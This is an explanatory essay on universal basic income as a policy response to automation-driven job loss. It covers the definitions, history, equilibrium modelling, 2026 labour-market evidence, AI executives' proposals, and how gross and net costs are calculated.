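# Universal basic income as a response to automation-driven job loss, and how equilibrium models represent it

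## What a basic income is and what an equilibrium model adds

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident of a country, whatever their income, wealth or work. The idea is old, but much of its present support comes from a newer fear that machines will take over so much paid work that wages can no longer support most households. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, counted 30 uses of the phrase "universal basic income" in New York Times articles in 2017 and none before 2014. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* gives the fear of automation as the main reason for the revival. Hoynes and Rothstein knew of no rich country that had ever paid everyone enough to live on, even as a pilot. Economists have therefore turned to mathematical models of a whole economy to study how a UBI would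 affect work, wages and taxes.

### The five parts of the definition

The usual definition of a basic income comes from *About basic income*, published by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. The payment must be regular, in cash, individual, universal and unconditional. A regular payment differs from a one-off grant, such as the lump sum at adulthood that Thomas Paine discussed in 1797. Cash excludes food, services and vouchers. An individual payment goes to each person, so a couple receives two payments. Universal means that rich and poor alike receive it, and unconditional means that nobody has to pass a means test, hold a job or look for one.

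BIEN's definition doesn't specify an amount, while Hoynes and Rothstein's requires a payment large enough to live on without other earnings. This difference affects what counts as evidence. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend out of oil revenue, recently between $1,000 and $2,000, which meets BIEN's five conditions but is far too small to meet Hoynes and Rothstein's definition. Many American proposals use $12,000 a year, which would have brought an adult living alone close to the 2017 poverty line of $12,752.

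A negative income tax pays most to people with no income and less as income rises. Moffitt (2003), in *Milton Friedman, the Negative Income Tax, and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare*, writes the benefit as B = G − tY, where G is the guarantee at zero income, Y is a person's other income and t is the rate at which the benefit shrinks. If G is $300 and t is 50%, someone with $500 of income receives $50, and the payment ends at $600. A basic income sets t to zero, so everyone receives G, and the tax system separately takes money back from the better-off. After those taxes, the two schemes can leave every person with the same income.

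As the Stanford Basic Income Lab uses the term, a guaranteed income is also regular, unconditional cash, but it goes only to a chosen group, typically people below an income threshold. Researchers don't always follow this distinction. Hoynes and Rothstein list among the UBI pilots an experiment by the Silicon Valley company Y Combinator that admitted only people aged 21 to 40 in households below their county's median income.

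Unemployment insurance covers only job loss, usually by replacing part of the old wage for a limited time while the worker looks for another job. For someone who has just lost a $60,000 salary, half the old wage is $2,500 a month, much more than a basic income of $1,000. But the insurance stops when the worker accepts a new job at $30,000, and it gives nothing to a school-leaver who never finds a first job. A basic income goes to both of them, and also to millions of people who have lost nothing.

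### From Friedman to Yang

The modern policy debate in the United States began with the economist Milton Friedman, whose *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) proposed the negative income tax, with the $300 guarantee and 50% rate used above, to replace what he called the "rag bag" of existing welfare measures. President Richard Nixon proposed a version of it in his *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System* (1969). A family of four with no earnings would receive $1,600 a year. Its first $720 of earnings would not reduce the benefit, and each dollar above that would reduce it by 50 cents. The plan covered only families with children and required employable adults to register for work or training. Nixon explicitly rejected a guaranteed income "for everyone". Friedman objected that the plan left other welfare programmes in place, so that a family on several of them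 could lose most of any extra dollar it earned. No guaranteed income plan got through Congress (Carmody 2017, *The Resurgence of Universal Basic Income*).

In Britain, the economist Anthony Atkinson brought the subject closer to its current form in this literature. In *Public Economics in Action* (1996), he analysed a basic income together with the flat income tax that would pay for it, without arguing for or against the combination. In a separate article, *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), he doubted that voters would support an unconditional payment and suggested one that required work or some other activity.

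Switzerland held the first national vote on a basic income on 5 June 2016, and 76.9% voted against. The Swiss government opposed the proposal in *“Unconditional basic income” popular initiative*, arguing that fewer people might work and that taxes would have to rise or other spending fall. The initiative's text set neither the amount nor the funding, but DW's *Swiss voters reject 'basic income'* (2016) reported a projected 2,500 francs a month for adults, then about $2,560. In the United States, the entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination promising $1,000 a month to every citizen over 18, funded partly by a 10% value-added tax. His main argument was automation. His campaign's page *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang 2020) predicted that a third of American workers could lose their jobs to technology within 12 years. He also expected the payment to cut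 bureaucracy, strengthen workers' bargaining power and improve health.

### How automation can raise output and hurt workers

Economists usually analyse automation by treating production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. When software can answer routine questions more cheaply than a call centre's staff, for example, the firm needs fewer people for the same number of calls, which is called the displacement effect. The lower cost also lets the firm cut prices or expand, and its customers have more to spend elsewhere. This raises the demand for labour in tasks that machines have not taken over, which is called the productivity effect. Over time firms also invent new tasks for people, such as checking the software's answers, which economists call reinstatement.

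Workers can lose while output grows because average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Suppose automation raises output per worker from $100,000 to $110,000. If the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, average pay rises from $60,000 to $62,700. If it falls to 51%, average pay drops to $56,100, even though output per worker is still 10% higher. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), whose framework most of this literature uses, shows that automation always lowers the labour share and may also lower the demand for labour, while new tasks always raise both. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect on wages depends on how easily AI can substitute for people. Wages fall if the two are perfect substitutes, but in the baseline case they rise while the labour share shrinks.

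The evidence suggests that automation causes job and wage losses, but it is uncertain how much new work offsets them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowers wages by 0.42% and the share of people in employment by 0.2 percentage points. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites these as the first causal estimates for local labour markets. But about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research by Autor and colleagues summarised in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026).

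It is harder to say whether that creation of new work has slowed. In Autor and colleagues' data, job titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4% of labour input in 2000, while those added from 2000 to 2018, a much longer period, made up 9.9% in 2018. That would fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that American reinstatement has weakened over three decades while displacement has sped up. But Lin, using a different list of titles, put new work at only 4.4% of employment in 2000, so the timing of any slowdown depends a good deal on how researchers count new work.

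The official labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The labour share index in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell again in the third quarter, to 1.6% below its level a year earlier. Automation is only one possible cause. Martinelli (2019), in *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, also points to the growing dominance of a few very large firms, and calls the evidence on where technology is taking the labour market highly ambiguous.

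### One town and a whole country

Suppose the national government pays $12,000 a year to each of the 10,000 adults in one town. This costs $120 million a year, or 48 cents per adult in a country with 250 million adults, so national taxes hardly change. Interest rates hardly change either, because they depend on saving and borrowing across the whole country. If the town's workers cut their hours, employers can hire from the next town at much the same wage. A researcher can learn how people respond to the money by comparing the town with a similar one nearby. This is a partial equilibrium analysis, which holds wages, interest rates and taxes fixed.

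If the country pays every adult $12,000, the average adult must give up the same amount in tax or lost public spending, and firms cannot hire from a neighboring town outside the program. A general equilibrium analysis lets wages, interest rates and taxes adjust until the hours people choose to work match the hours firms want, household savings match the capital firms use, and tax revenue covers the payments.

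*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows formally that an equal transfer leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, so the effect of a basic income on inequality depends on who pays for it. Suppose a country has two people, one earning $20,000 and the other $100,000. If each received $12,000 and nobody were taxed to fund it, the gap between them would still be $80,000. Measures based on ratios would improve, because the higher income would fall from 5 times the lower to 3.5 times. If a flat 20% income tax raised the $24,000 instead, the two would end up with $28,000 and $92,000, and the gap would shrink to $64,000.

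That calculation assumes that nobody reacts. If the tax leads each of them to earn 5% less, total income falls from $120,000 to $114,000 and the 20% tax raises only $22,800. The rate then has to rise to about 21%, which discourages work a little more, and so on until the budget balances. With millions of households that differ in age, savings and skill, economists can't follow these rounds by hand, so they solve for the end point on a computer.

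Hansak (2023), in *Quantifying the Effects of Basic Income Programs in the Presence of Automation*, notes that trials such as the American income experiments of the 1970s observe only a small group of recipients, so they miss economy-wide effects and the reactions of firms. Alaska's dividend, which goes to a whole state, hints at what small trials miss. Jones and Marinescu found that it had no effect on employment, and they suggest that recipients' extra spending created enough demand for labour to offset any wish to work less. Equilibrium models can also give results that few people would guess by looking only at households. Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, proves that in one model work and welfare each move steadily in one direction as the basic income grows, but the stock market does not.

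The price of a model is that its author has to assume how households and firms behave, and a wrong assumption carries through to every result. Most of the disagreement between published models concerns the size, and sometimes the sign, of five channels:

1. Insurance. Few people can buy private cover against a lasting fall in their wage. A basic income continues through the bad years, which is worth most to people with little saved.
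2. The income effect. People with more money can afford more free time, so some work less even if an hour of work pays exactly what it did before.
3. The substitution effect of the tax. A higher tax lowers the take-home pay from an extra hour, which makes work less attractive. For some poor families the effect runs the other way. Carmody describes families who lose $90 in benefits when they earn an extra $100, and a basic income that replaced those benefits would let them keep more of it.
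4. Lower saving and capital. Households that can count on a payment need a smaller reserve, and taxes leave them less to save. Firms then have fewer machines and buildings to work with. The direction is open to dispute: Hansak cites a model by Luduvice in which saving rises.
5. Changed wages and interest rates. If people work fewer hours, labour becomes scarce and wages rise. If capital shrinks, workers produce less per hour and wages fall, while interest rates go up. The net result depends on which shrinks more.

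### Measuring who gains, and when

Some of these channels make a person better off and others make them worse off, so economists need a single measure of the overall effect. Output is unsuitable because it falls when people work less but doesn't count the free time they gain. Most of these studies use consumption-equivalent welfare, the percentage change in lifetime consumption that would have the same effect on a person's well-being as the policy. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, a figure of −2% means the policy is as bad as losing $800 of spending every year for life.

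The effects of a basic income also depend on when they are measured. A steady state is the long-run state in which the economy's totals have stopped changing. For example, the capital stock might stay at four times yearly output while individual households still gain and lose jobs. The transition is the period of adjustment toward a steady state, such as the twenty years in which the capital stock falls from 4 to 3.7 times output after a reform.

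Comparing steady states and following people through the transition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. In Hansak's model of the American economy, most workers choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in the economy, would rather be born into the steady state without a basic income. The steady state with the payment has fewer college graduates, lower output and lower average consumption. Yet a majority of the people alive when the reform begins would vote for it. Many of them receive the payment while the economy still has the graduates who chose college under the old rules. Conesa and colleagues, by Hansak's account, found the reverse for a generous basic income with a progressive tax on consumption, with gains for people born into the reformed economy and large losses for households living through the change.

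## The proposals for an AI economy and the objections to them

Most people who now propose a basic income for an AI economy tie it to a large and lasting fall in demand for workers, which hasn't happened yet. Modelers can assume a fall of any size, but judging a real proposal also requires knowing how much of the fall has already taken place. American figures up to December 2026 don't give a clear answer.

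### The evidence on job losses

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It has stayed below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The rate covers people who have no job and are looking for one, so it leaves out people who have given up looking. It also doesn't show why people lost their jobs.

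The Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count may be too low, because it covers only announced layoffs for which the company named AI and so leaves out firms that stop replacing people who leave. It may also be too high, since a company that hired too many people in 2021 might prefer to blame AI when it explains layoffs to investors. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, roughly double the pace of the announced layoffs.

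Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a similar count every month. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May and for only 1,265 in October. In November the figure rose to 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These swings have more to do with when large companies publish their plans and which reason they give than with changes in AI's ability to replace people. Some of the plans also extend years ahead. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, as Blumenfeld reported in *Challenger Report* (2026).

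AI accounts for 21% of the job cuts that American employers announced in the first 11 months of 2026. But the total, 692,510, was 41% lower than a year earlier, so AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has added that some companies cut staff to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Those people also lose their jobs because of AI, but they might get them back if the spending slowed.

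The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, which puts the number of US white-collar jobs 1.5 million below the pre-pandemic trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from people employers never hired, so neither layoff count captures it. In a labour force of about 170 million, 1.5 million people would be nearly one percentage point of unemployment.

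The estimate is weak evidence about AI, though. It assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before 2020. The decline also began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms made much use of AI, and at the end of a year of steep rises in interest rates. The institute itself calls AI only a possible cause.

Comparing industries or workers that use AI to different degrees gives better evidence of how AI affects employment. Goldman finds that sectors with more AI use have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a statistically significant link. Some of those sectors, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, had reviewed 18 months of the company's research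 and seen no significant effect on the American labour market yet. AI is also creating jobs. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

Forecasts of job loss are gloomier than the record so far. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. If they do so again, a calm labour market in 2026 is poor evidence about the next downturn. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. The losses would be painful for the people affected, but they amount to less than 2% of German employment.

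### Who proposes what

The most carefully hedged proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) puts a basic income at the end of a sequence of policies. Governments would first measure displacement properly, then try to slow it with wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. They would move to long-term income support, for example through a universal basic income, only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund this support.

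He gives no amount for the payment and is unclear about who would receive it. He describes income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", which doesn't fit a universal payment. The condition is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell in the first two years of a slump whether the demand for labour has fallen permanently.

Anthropic (2026) put numbers on the sequence in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published with the essay. The framework has three tiers: unemployment of around 5%, around 10%, and above its historical peaks. A basic income appears only in the top tier, on a list of candidates that also includes public wealth funds and part-ownership of AI firms by workers, and the company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" at that level. The threshold for the top tier is unclear, because the highest monthly rate in the modern American series, which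 starts in 1948, is 14.8% in April 2020, while estimates for 1933 are around 25%.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough, as Knight reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). He now favours public wealth funds, which would give citizens a stake in AI companies, or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of computing capacity to use, sell or give away. The value of that share would rise and fall with the price of computing, so it would not give poor households a predictable income, which is the main attraction of a basic income for them.

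Altman's earlier version, in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), was much more specific. He proposed a fund that would collect a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and of private land, and he estimated that it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the most ambitious promises with the least detail. He has called for a government-funded "universal high income" and predicts that AI and robots will make work optional in 10 to 20 years. According to Knight, he also thinks people will not need to save because nobody will be poor. This would matter in an economic model because household saving finances part of the machines and data centres that firms use. If people believed him and stopped saving, someone else would have to finance that part.

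Ministers in two European governments have raised the idea without adopting it. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, suggested in January 2026 that some form of basic income, along with lifelong retraining, could soften the decline of industries that AI wipes out. In Germany, according to Mureithi, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has accepted that the question deserves serious consideration. Karsten Wildberger, his minister for digital transformation, went further, suggesting that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption. Mureithi reports no amount, start date or source of funds from either Merz or Wildberger.

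The Trump administration has offered little more than a hint. In June 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public, according to Fortune (2026). The closest thing to a basic income in American law is the investment accounts that the federal government opens for children at birth, which are more like Thomas Paine's one-off grant than a regular income.

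Andrew Yang's campaign plan of 2020 makes a useful yardstick, because it answered most of the questions that the newer proposals leave open.

| | Amount | Who receives it | What starts it | What it replaces | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, 2020 | $1,000 a month | Every citizen over 18 | Nothing, it starts at once | Some existing benefits, if the recipient chooses | Partly a 10% value-added tax |
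| Amodei, 2026 | Not stated | "A significant fraction" of workers, or everyone | A permanent fall in labour demand | Not stated | Taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Unemployment above historical peaks | Follows on from extended unemployment benefits | Candidates include capital gains, consumption and AI-use taxes |
| Altman, 2026 | A share whose value varies | All citizens | Not stated | Not stated | Stakes in AI companies or computing capacity |
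| Musk, 2026 | "High" | Everyone | Not stated | Not stated | The government |

An economist who wanted to model any of the bottom four proposals would first have to invent most of the policy details, and each choice would change the result.

The choice of trigger depends on what the payment is for. Mureithi distinguishes a safety net for people who lose work to AI from a means of sharing the wealth that AI creates. A safety net can start when the losses arrive, but a share in the wealth need not wait for them, because profits may grow while most people still have jobs. The difference also matters in a model because households look ahead. If people know that a payment will begin once unemployment passes 15%, they can save a little less today, even if unemployment never reaches that level.

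A trigger based on unemployment could also miss a large shift of income from workers to owners of capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarised three scenarios from Anthropic. In the one with the largest effect, the share of income going to workers falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 while the economy becomes about a third larger. Workers as a group then earn about what they would have earned without AI (45% of 1.33 is about 60% of 1), while the income of capital owners rises by more than 80% (from 40% of 1 to 55% of 1.33). This could happen without record unemployment. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share, but it attaches no thresholds to them.

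Whether poor people gain from a basic income can depend on which existing programmes it replaces. For example, a disabled person who receives $18,000 a year from existing programmes would have $30,000 if a basic income of $12,000 were added to them. If it replaced them, the same person would lose $6,000 a year, while a software engineer earning $200,000 would gain $12,000 before tax.

### Whether to wait

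Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the predicted mass job loss has not happened. The 2026 figures support this. Unemployment is a full percentage point below Anthropic's lowest tier, and Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market that Goldman expects to last another year. A country that introduced a full basic income now would raise taxes on nearly all its workers to insure against job losses that may never happen.

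Bourne's objection is strong against Yang, who wanted to start immediately, and the 12 years covered by his forecast of job losses are now about half over. The objection is much weaker against Amodei, who agrees that the condition for a basic income has not been met. Amodei worries about speed because he expects Congress to take years to pass a law while AI changes within months.

One compromise is to pass the law now and have payments begin automatically if job losses become severe. The United States has tried this with unemployment insurance. Its Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, lengthens payments when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic's framework, the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it. A basic income would need a better trigger, designed for a shock nobody has seen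 before.

### Help for everyone or for those who need it

Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad argue in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) that targeted programmes do more good per dollar than a UBI. A simple calculation supports this view. If AI left 10 million American adults without adequate earnings and the government had $120 billion a year to spend, it could give each of them $12,000 a year, or it could give each of the country's 250 million adults $480, which is too little to live on.

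Supporters reply that this compares the wrong amounts, because the government can pay everyone $12,000 and tax it back from those who kept their jobs. This would require much higher tax rates, though, and the total cost depends on how people respond to them.

A better reply is that targeting requires an official to decide who counts as a victim of AI. That official would face the same difficulty as the economists counting layoffs. A company can blame AI for layoffs caused by a bad year, and a worker shut out by a hiring freeze has no layoff notice to show. Many of Burning Glass's missing workers were never hired. For decades the United States ran a similar scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers only after the Department of Labor certified that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It is easier to prove that a factory moved to Mexico than that AI kept a young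 worker from being hired.

Kearney and Mogstad's argument still holds despite this objection if the government targets low income regardless of its cause. A negative income tax does this, and food assistance and tax credits for low earners do it less precisely. Poor people get help whether they lost their wages to a robot, a recession or an illness. But the help shrinks as they earn more, so some gain little from taking a job.

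### Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retention incentives

Many economists who accept that AI will eliminate jobs would prefer to improve workers' existing insurance. Brookings, the Washington research institute, lists more generous unemployment insurance among the proposals now being discussed. One reason to raise benefits is that AI threatens white-collar workers, and current benefits do not adequately replace their higher salaries.

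Unemployment insurance has the best evidence behind it. Congress extended benefits well beyond their usual length during the Great Recession and the pandemic. The research that Anthropic reviews found that the extensions did little to stop people looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Spending drops sharply when the benefits run out. The weak point of unemployment insurance is its administration. During the pandemic, many states had old computer systems that couldn't handle the number of claims, took months to set up the extensions, and made billions of dollars of improper payments. A basic income avoids some of these failures because nobody has to check whether a claimant lost a job, but the government still needs a reliable list of people and bank accounts.

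Anthropic proposes a monthly payment for people who have used up their benefits, and for new entrants who can show that they have looked for work without success. If unemployment becomes very high, it proposes that benefits also last longer and gradually move towards a common floor, arguing that paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier is hard to justify after several years.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* presents this floor as a step towards a universal basic income, and it is one, but the floor would go only to people without adequate work. Suppose it is $1,200 a month and an unemployed person finds a part-time job paying $2,000 a month. If the job ends the benefit, the person is only $800 better off and has in effect lost 60% of the new wage. With a basic income of $1,200, that person would have $3,200 before tax. Losing the benefit hardly matters when unemployment lasts six months,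 but when it lasts ten years it may decide whether people ever go back to work, and the case for a basic income over insurance becomes much stronger.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers some or all of the difference between their old salary and a lower new one. Amodei describes a scheme that would pay the whole difference, while Anthropic's version has a cap and a time limit. If a scheme covered half the difference, a worker who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year for a while and would have less reason to hold out for a job that no longer exists. Displaced workers aged 35 and over would probably benefit most, since Goldman found that they are taking the biggest hit, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

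The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. An American study by Hyman and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, suggests that the scheme pays for itself because people return to work sooner, draw less unemployment benefit and pay more income tax. Studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance is also designed for workers who can find a new job and whose pay will then rise again. If AI permanently lowered pay across most occupations, the subsidy would run out while wages stayed low.

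Retention incentives are meant to prevent layoffs. Anthropic proposes tax credits over several years for companies that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different roles. Such credits can protect jobs through a temporary shock, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business. They also invite fraud, because a company can claim the credit for people it would have kept anyway. At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would add government rules on the pace of displacement. The rules would apply to every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

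Anthropic also concedes that some of these measures could do harm if the loss of work turned out to be permanent, because they tie income more tightly to having a job, and it expects to phase some of them out in that case. The choice between insurance and a basic income therefore depends largely on a forecast of whether people who lose one job will find another, which favors insurance, or many of them never will, which favors a basic income. Firms and households would not know for years which of these was happening.

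### What work gives besides money

Amodei and the critics of basic income both think that money is the smaller part of the problem. He considers people's need for meaning and purpose "ultimately more important" than their need for income, and he doubts that policy can supply meaning and purpose directly. Anthropic would like part of any AI surplus to pay for more jobs in care, education and other work with people, and admits that this preference rests on a value judgement.

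In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh paid work and others about the same amount of cash without work, and compared both with a control group. Work substantially improved people's mental well-being, but the cash alone did not. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay. However, the refugees had almost nothing else to do and the jobs lasted only weeks, so the results may not apply to a retired teacher with a garden and grandchildren, or to a laid-off accountant with savings.

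A basic income doesn't stop anyone from working, which weakens the objection. Someone who uses the payment to leave a job presumably finds the job worth less than the free time. The objection does describe people who want work and can't find it, but they would be unhappy with or without the payment. For them, the relevant alternative to a basic income is spending the same money on public jobs.

In most economic models, work lowers a worker's welfare except through the wages it brings, so losing an hour of work counts as a gain that partly offsets the lost wages. If the refugees' experience holds more widely, these models understate the harm of involuntary job loss.

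Bargaining power is the harder problem. Yang argued that a basic income would strengthen workers, because a person with $1,000 a month can turn down a bad job. That works as long as the employer needs somebody to take the job. Workers have historically won higher pay and shorter hours because they could stop production by striking. If machines did most of the work, a strike would achieve little, and people who lived on a basic income would depend on governments that could cut it or attach conditions. Altman's preference for ownership is one response, since shares are harder to take away than a government payment. But shareholders would have some say over the companies only if the shares carried votes, which proposals for AI dividends rarely mention.

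## What a basic income costs and who pays for it

Opponents of a basic income usually quote its gross cost, the sum of all the payments. Supporters prefer the net cost, which leaves out money that people pay in tax and get back as a grant. The gross cost can be four or five times the net cost of the same policy, so both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether a country can afford it.

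### Gross and net cost

Suppose a country has three people, who earn $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000. The government pays each of them $12,000 and raises the money with a flat 20% tax on earnings.

| Earnings | Grant | Tax | Net change | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 | $28,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 | $92,000 |

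The gross cost is $36,000, or 20% of the country's income. But the middle person pays $12,000 in tax and gets $12,000 back, and the richest person gets back more than half of the tax they pay. The net transfer from the richest person to the poorest is only $8,000, or 4.4% of the country's income.

If G is the grant, t the tax rate and y a person's income, the person's net gain is G − t·y. It is zero at the break-even income, G/t, which here is $12,000 / 0.2 = $60,000. When a flat tax on all income raises exactly enough to pay for the grant, the break-even income equals the average income. A few very high incomes pull the average well above the median, so most people gain on paper. Chang, Han and Kim (2024), in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, put the median American household income at $61,937 in 2018 and the average at $87,864.

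The net cost also depends on how unequal incomes are. If all three people earned $60,000, each person's tax would equal their grant. If one person earned the whole $180,000 and the other two earned nothing, the same grant and 20% tax would transfer $24,000 to the other two, or 13% of total income. Automation that concentrated income would therefore raise the net cost of a basic income, even if the gross cost and the tax rate stayed the same.

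### The same incomes from a negative income tax

A negative income tax can produce the same final incomes as a basic income. Suppose the guarantee is again $12,000 and the benefit shrinks by 20 cents for each dollar earned. The person earning $20,000 receives $8,000, and the person earning $60,000 receives nothing. The government taxes income above $60,000 at 20%, so the person earning $100,000 pays $8,000. All three end up with the same income as before and keep 80 cents of any extra dollar they earn, but the programme's recorded cost is $8,000 instead of $36,000.

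Chang and colleagues prove that this works for any distribution of incomes under a flat tax, and that the negative income tax always has the smaller budget because it pays only people with below-average incomes, and pays them only their net gain. In their model, fitted to the American economy, a basic income of 20% of average income costs about 15.4% of GDP, and the equivalent negative income tax costs 3.8%. The basic income costs less than 20% of GDP because household income in the model excludes the part of GDP that replaces worn-out capital. Households behave identically under the two schemes, and in the long run both leave average welfare slightly lower than no scheme would.

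The 3.8% net cost is probably too low for the real United States, because incomes in the model are too equal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all, is 0.33 in the model and 0.53 in the survey data that Chang and colleagues use for comparison. If the net cost rose in proportion to the Gini coefficient, it would be nearer 6% of GDP.

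Even careful work can mix up gross and net costs. Chang and colleagues also search for the best version of each scheme, and report that the best negative income tax does slightly better than the best basic income on a much smaller budget, but they compare the negative income tax's net cost, 2.3% of GDP, with the basic income's gross cost, 6.0%. In their model, only about a quarter of the basic income's gross cost is redistributed between people, or about 1.5% of GDP. The negative income tax therefore redistributes more, and it pays more than twice as much to someone with no income.

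### Where the two schemes differ in practice

The equality assumes that everyone receives the right amount at the right time. Suppose someone earning $5,000 a month loses their job on 1 July and earns $30,000 that year. Under both schemes, this person is due a net $6,000. The basic income continues at $1,000 a month after the wages and the tax on them stop, so the person receives the full $6,000 by the end of December. If the government calculates the negative income tax from annual returns, the $6,000 comes the following spring, long after the August rent is due. Monthly payments would solve this, but people would have to report their income every month and repay any overpayment.

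Many people who are eligible for means-tested benefits don't claim them. According to Hoynes and Rothstein, only about half of eligible families took up Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main American cash welfare programme until 1996, partly because of stigma. Take-up of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal payment to low earners that reaches much further up the income scale, is 80% or more. A negative income tax with 50% take-up would cost less than a basic income only because half the people it was meant for wouldn't receive it.

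Means-tested programmes also tend to base benefits on family income and pay a couple less than two single people. If the guarantee were $12,000 for one adult and $18,000 for two, a couple would lose $6,000 a year by moving in together. An individual basic income avoids this but gives more to couples, even though they share rent and heating.

Paying a basic income as a separate universal payment could help or hurt it politically. Hoynes and Rothstein suggest that it might let even rich taxpayers believe they benefit, and might make everyone feel included. But it also forces the government to announce a very large tax rise, whereas a negative income tax can hide the same redistribution in the tax tables.

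### The bill for the United States

The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* put the number of US residents aged 18 and over at 269.8 million in July 2025. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year. A version limited to citizens, like Yang's, would cost somewhat less.

In the budget year that ended in September 2026, the federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The basic income payments would equal 60% of that revenue. They would also exceed the $2.85 trillion that the individual income tax raised, so funding them through this tax alone would require more than doubling its revenue.

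Borrowing the money isn't a serious option. The US had a reported annual deficit of $1.99 trillion (Burns, 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). Adding the basic income would raise it to $5.2 trillion, almost twice the deficit of 2021, when the government was paying for pandemic relief.

Figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) imply a GDP of about $32 trillion, so the gross cost is about 10% of GDP. Federal revenue averaged 17.3% of GDP between 1976 and 2025 and would have to rise to about 27% to cover it.

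The tax rate depends on how much income the tax covers. A flat tax on $24 trillion, about the share of GDP that households receive in the model of Chang and colleagues, would have a rate of 13.5% and a break-even income of about $89,000 per adult. Real income taxes miss a lot of this income, such as employers' payments for health insurance. With a base of $16 trillion, the rate would be about 20% and the break-even taxable income about $59,000. Both rates would be on top of existing taxes.

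The net cost is harder to calculate. If it were a quarter of the gross cost, as in the model, it would be about $0.8 trillion. Adjusting for the greater inequality of real American incomes raises it to roughly $1.2 trillion. Both figures are rough and assume that nobody works less.

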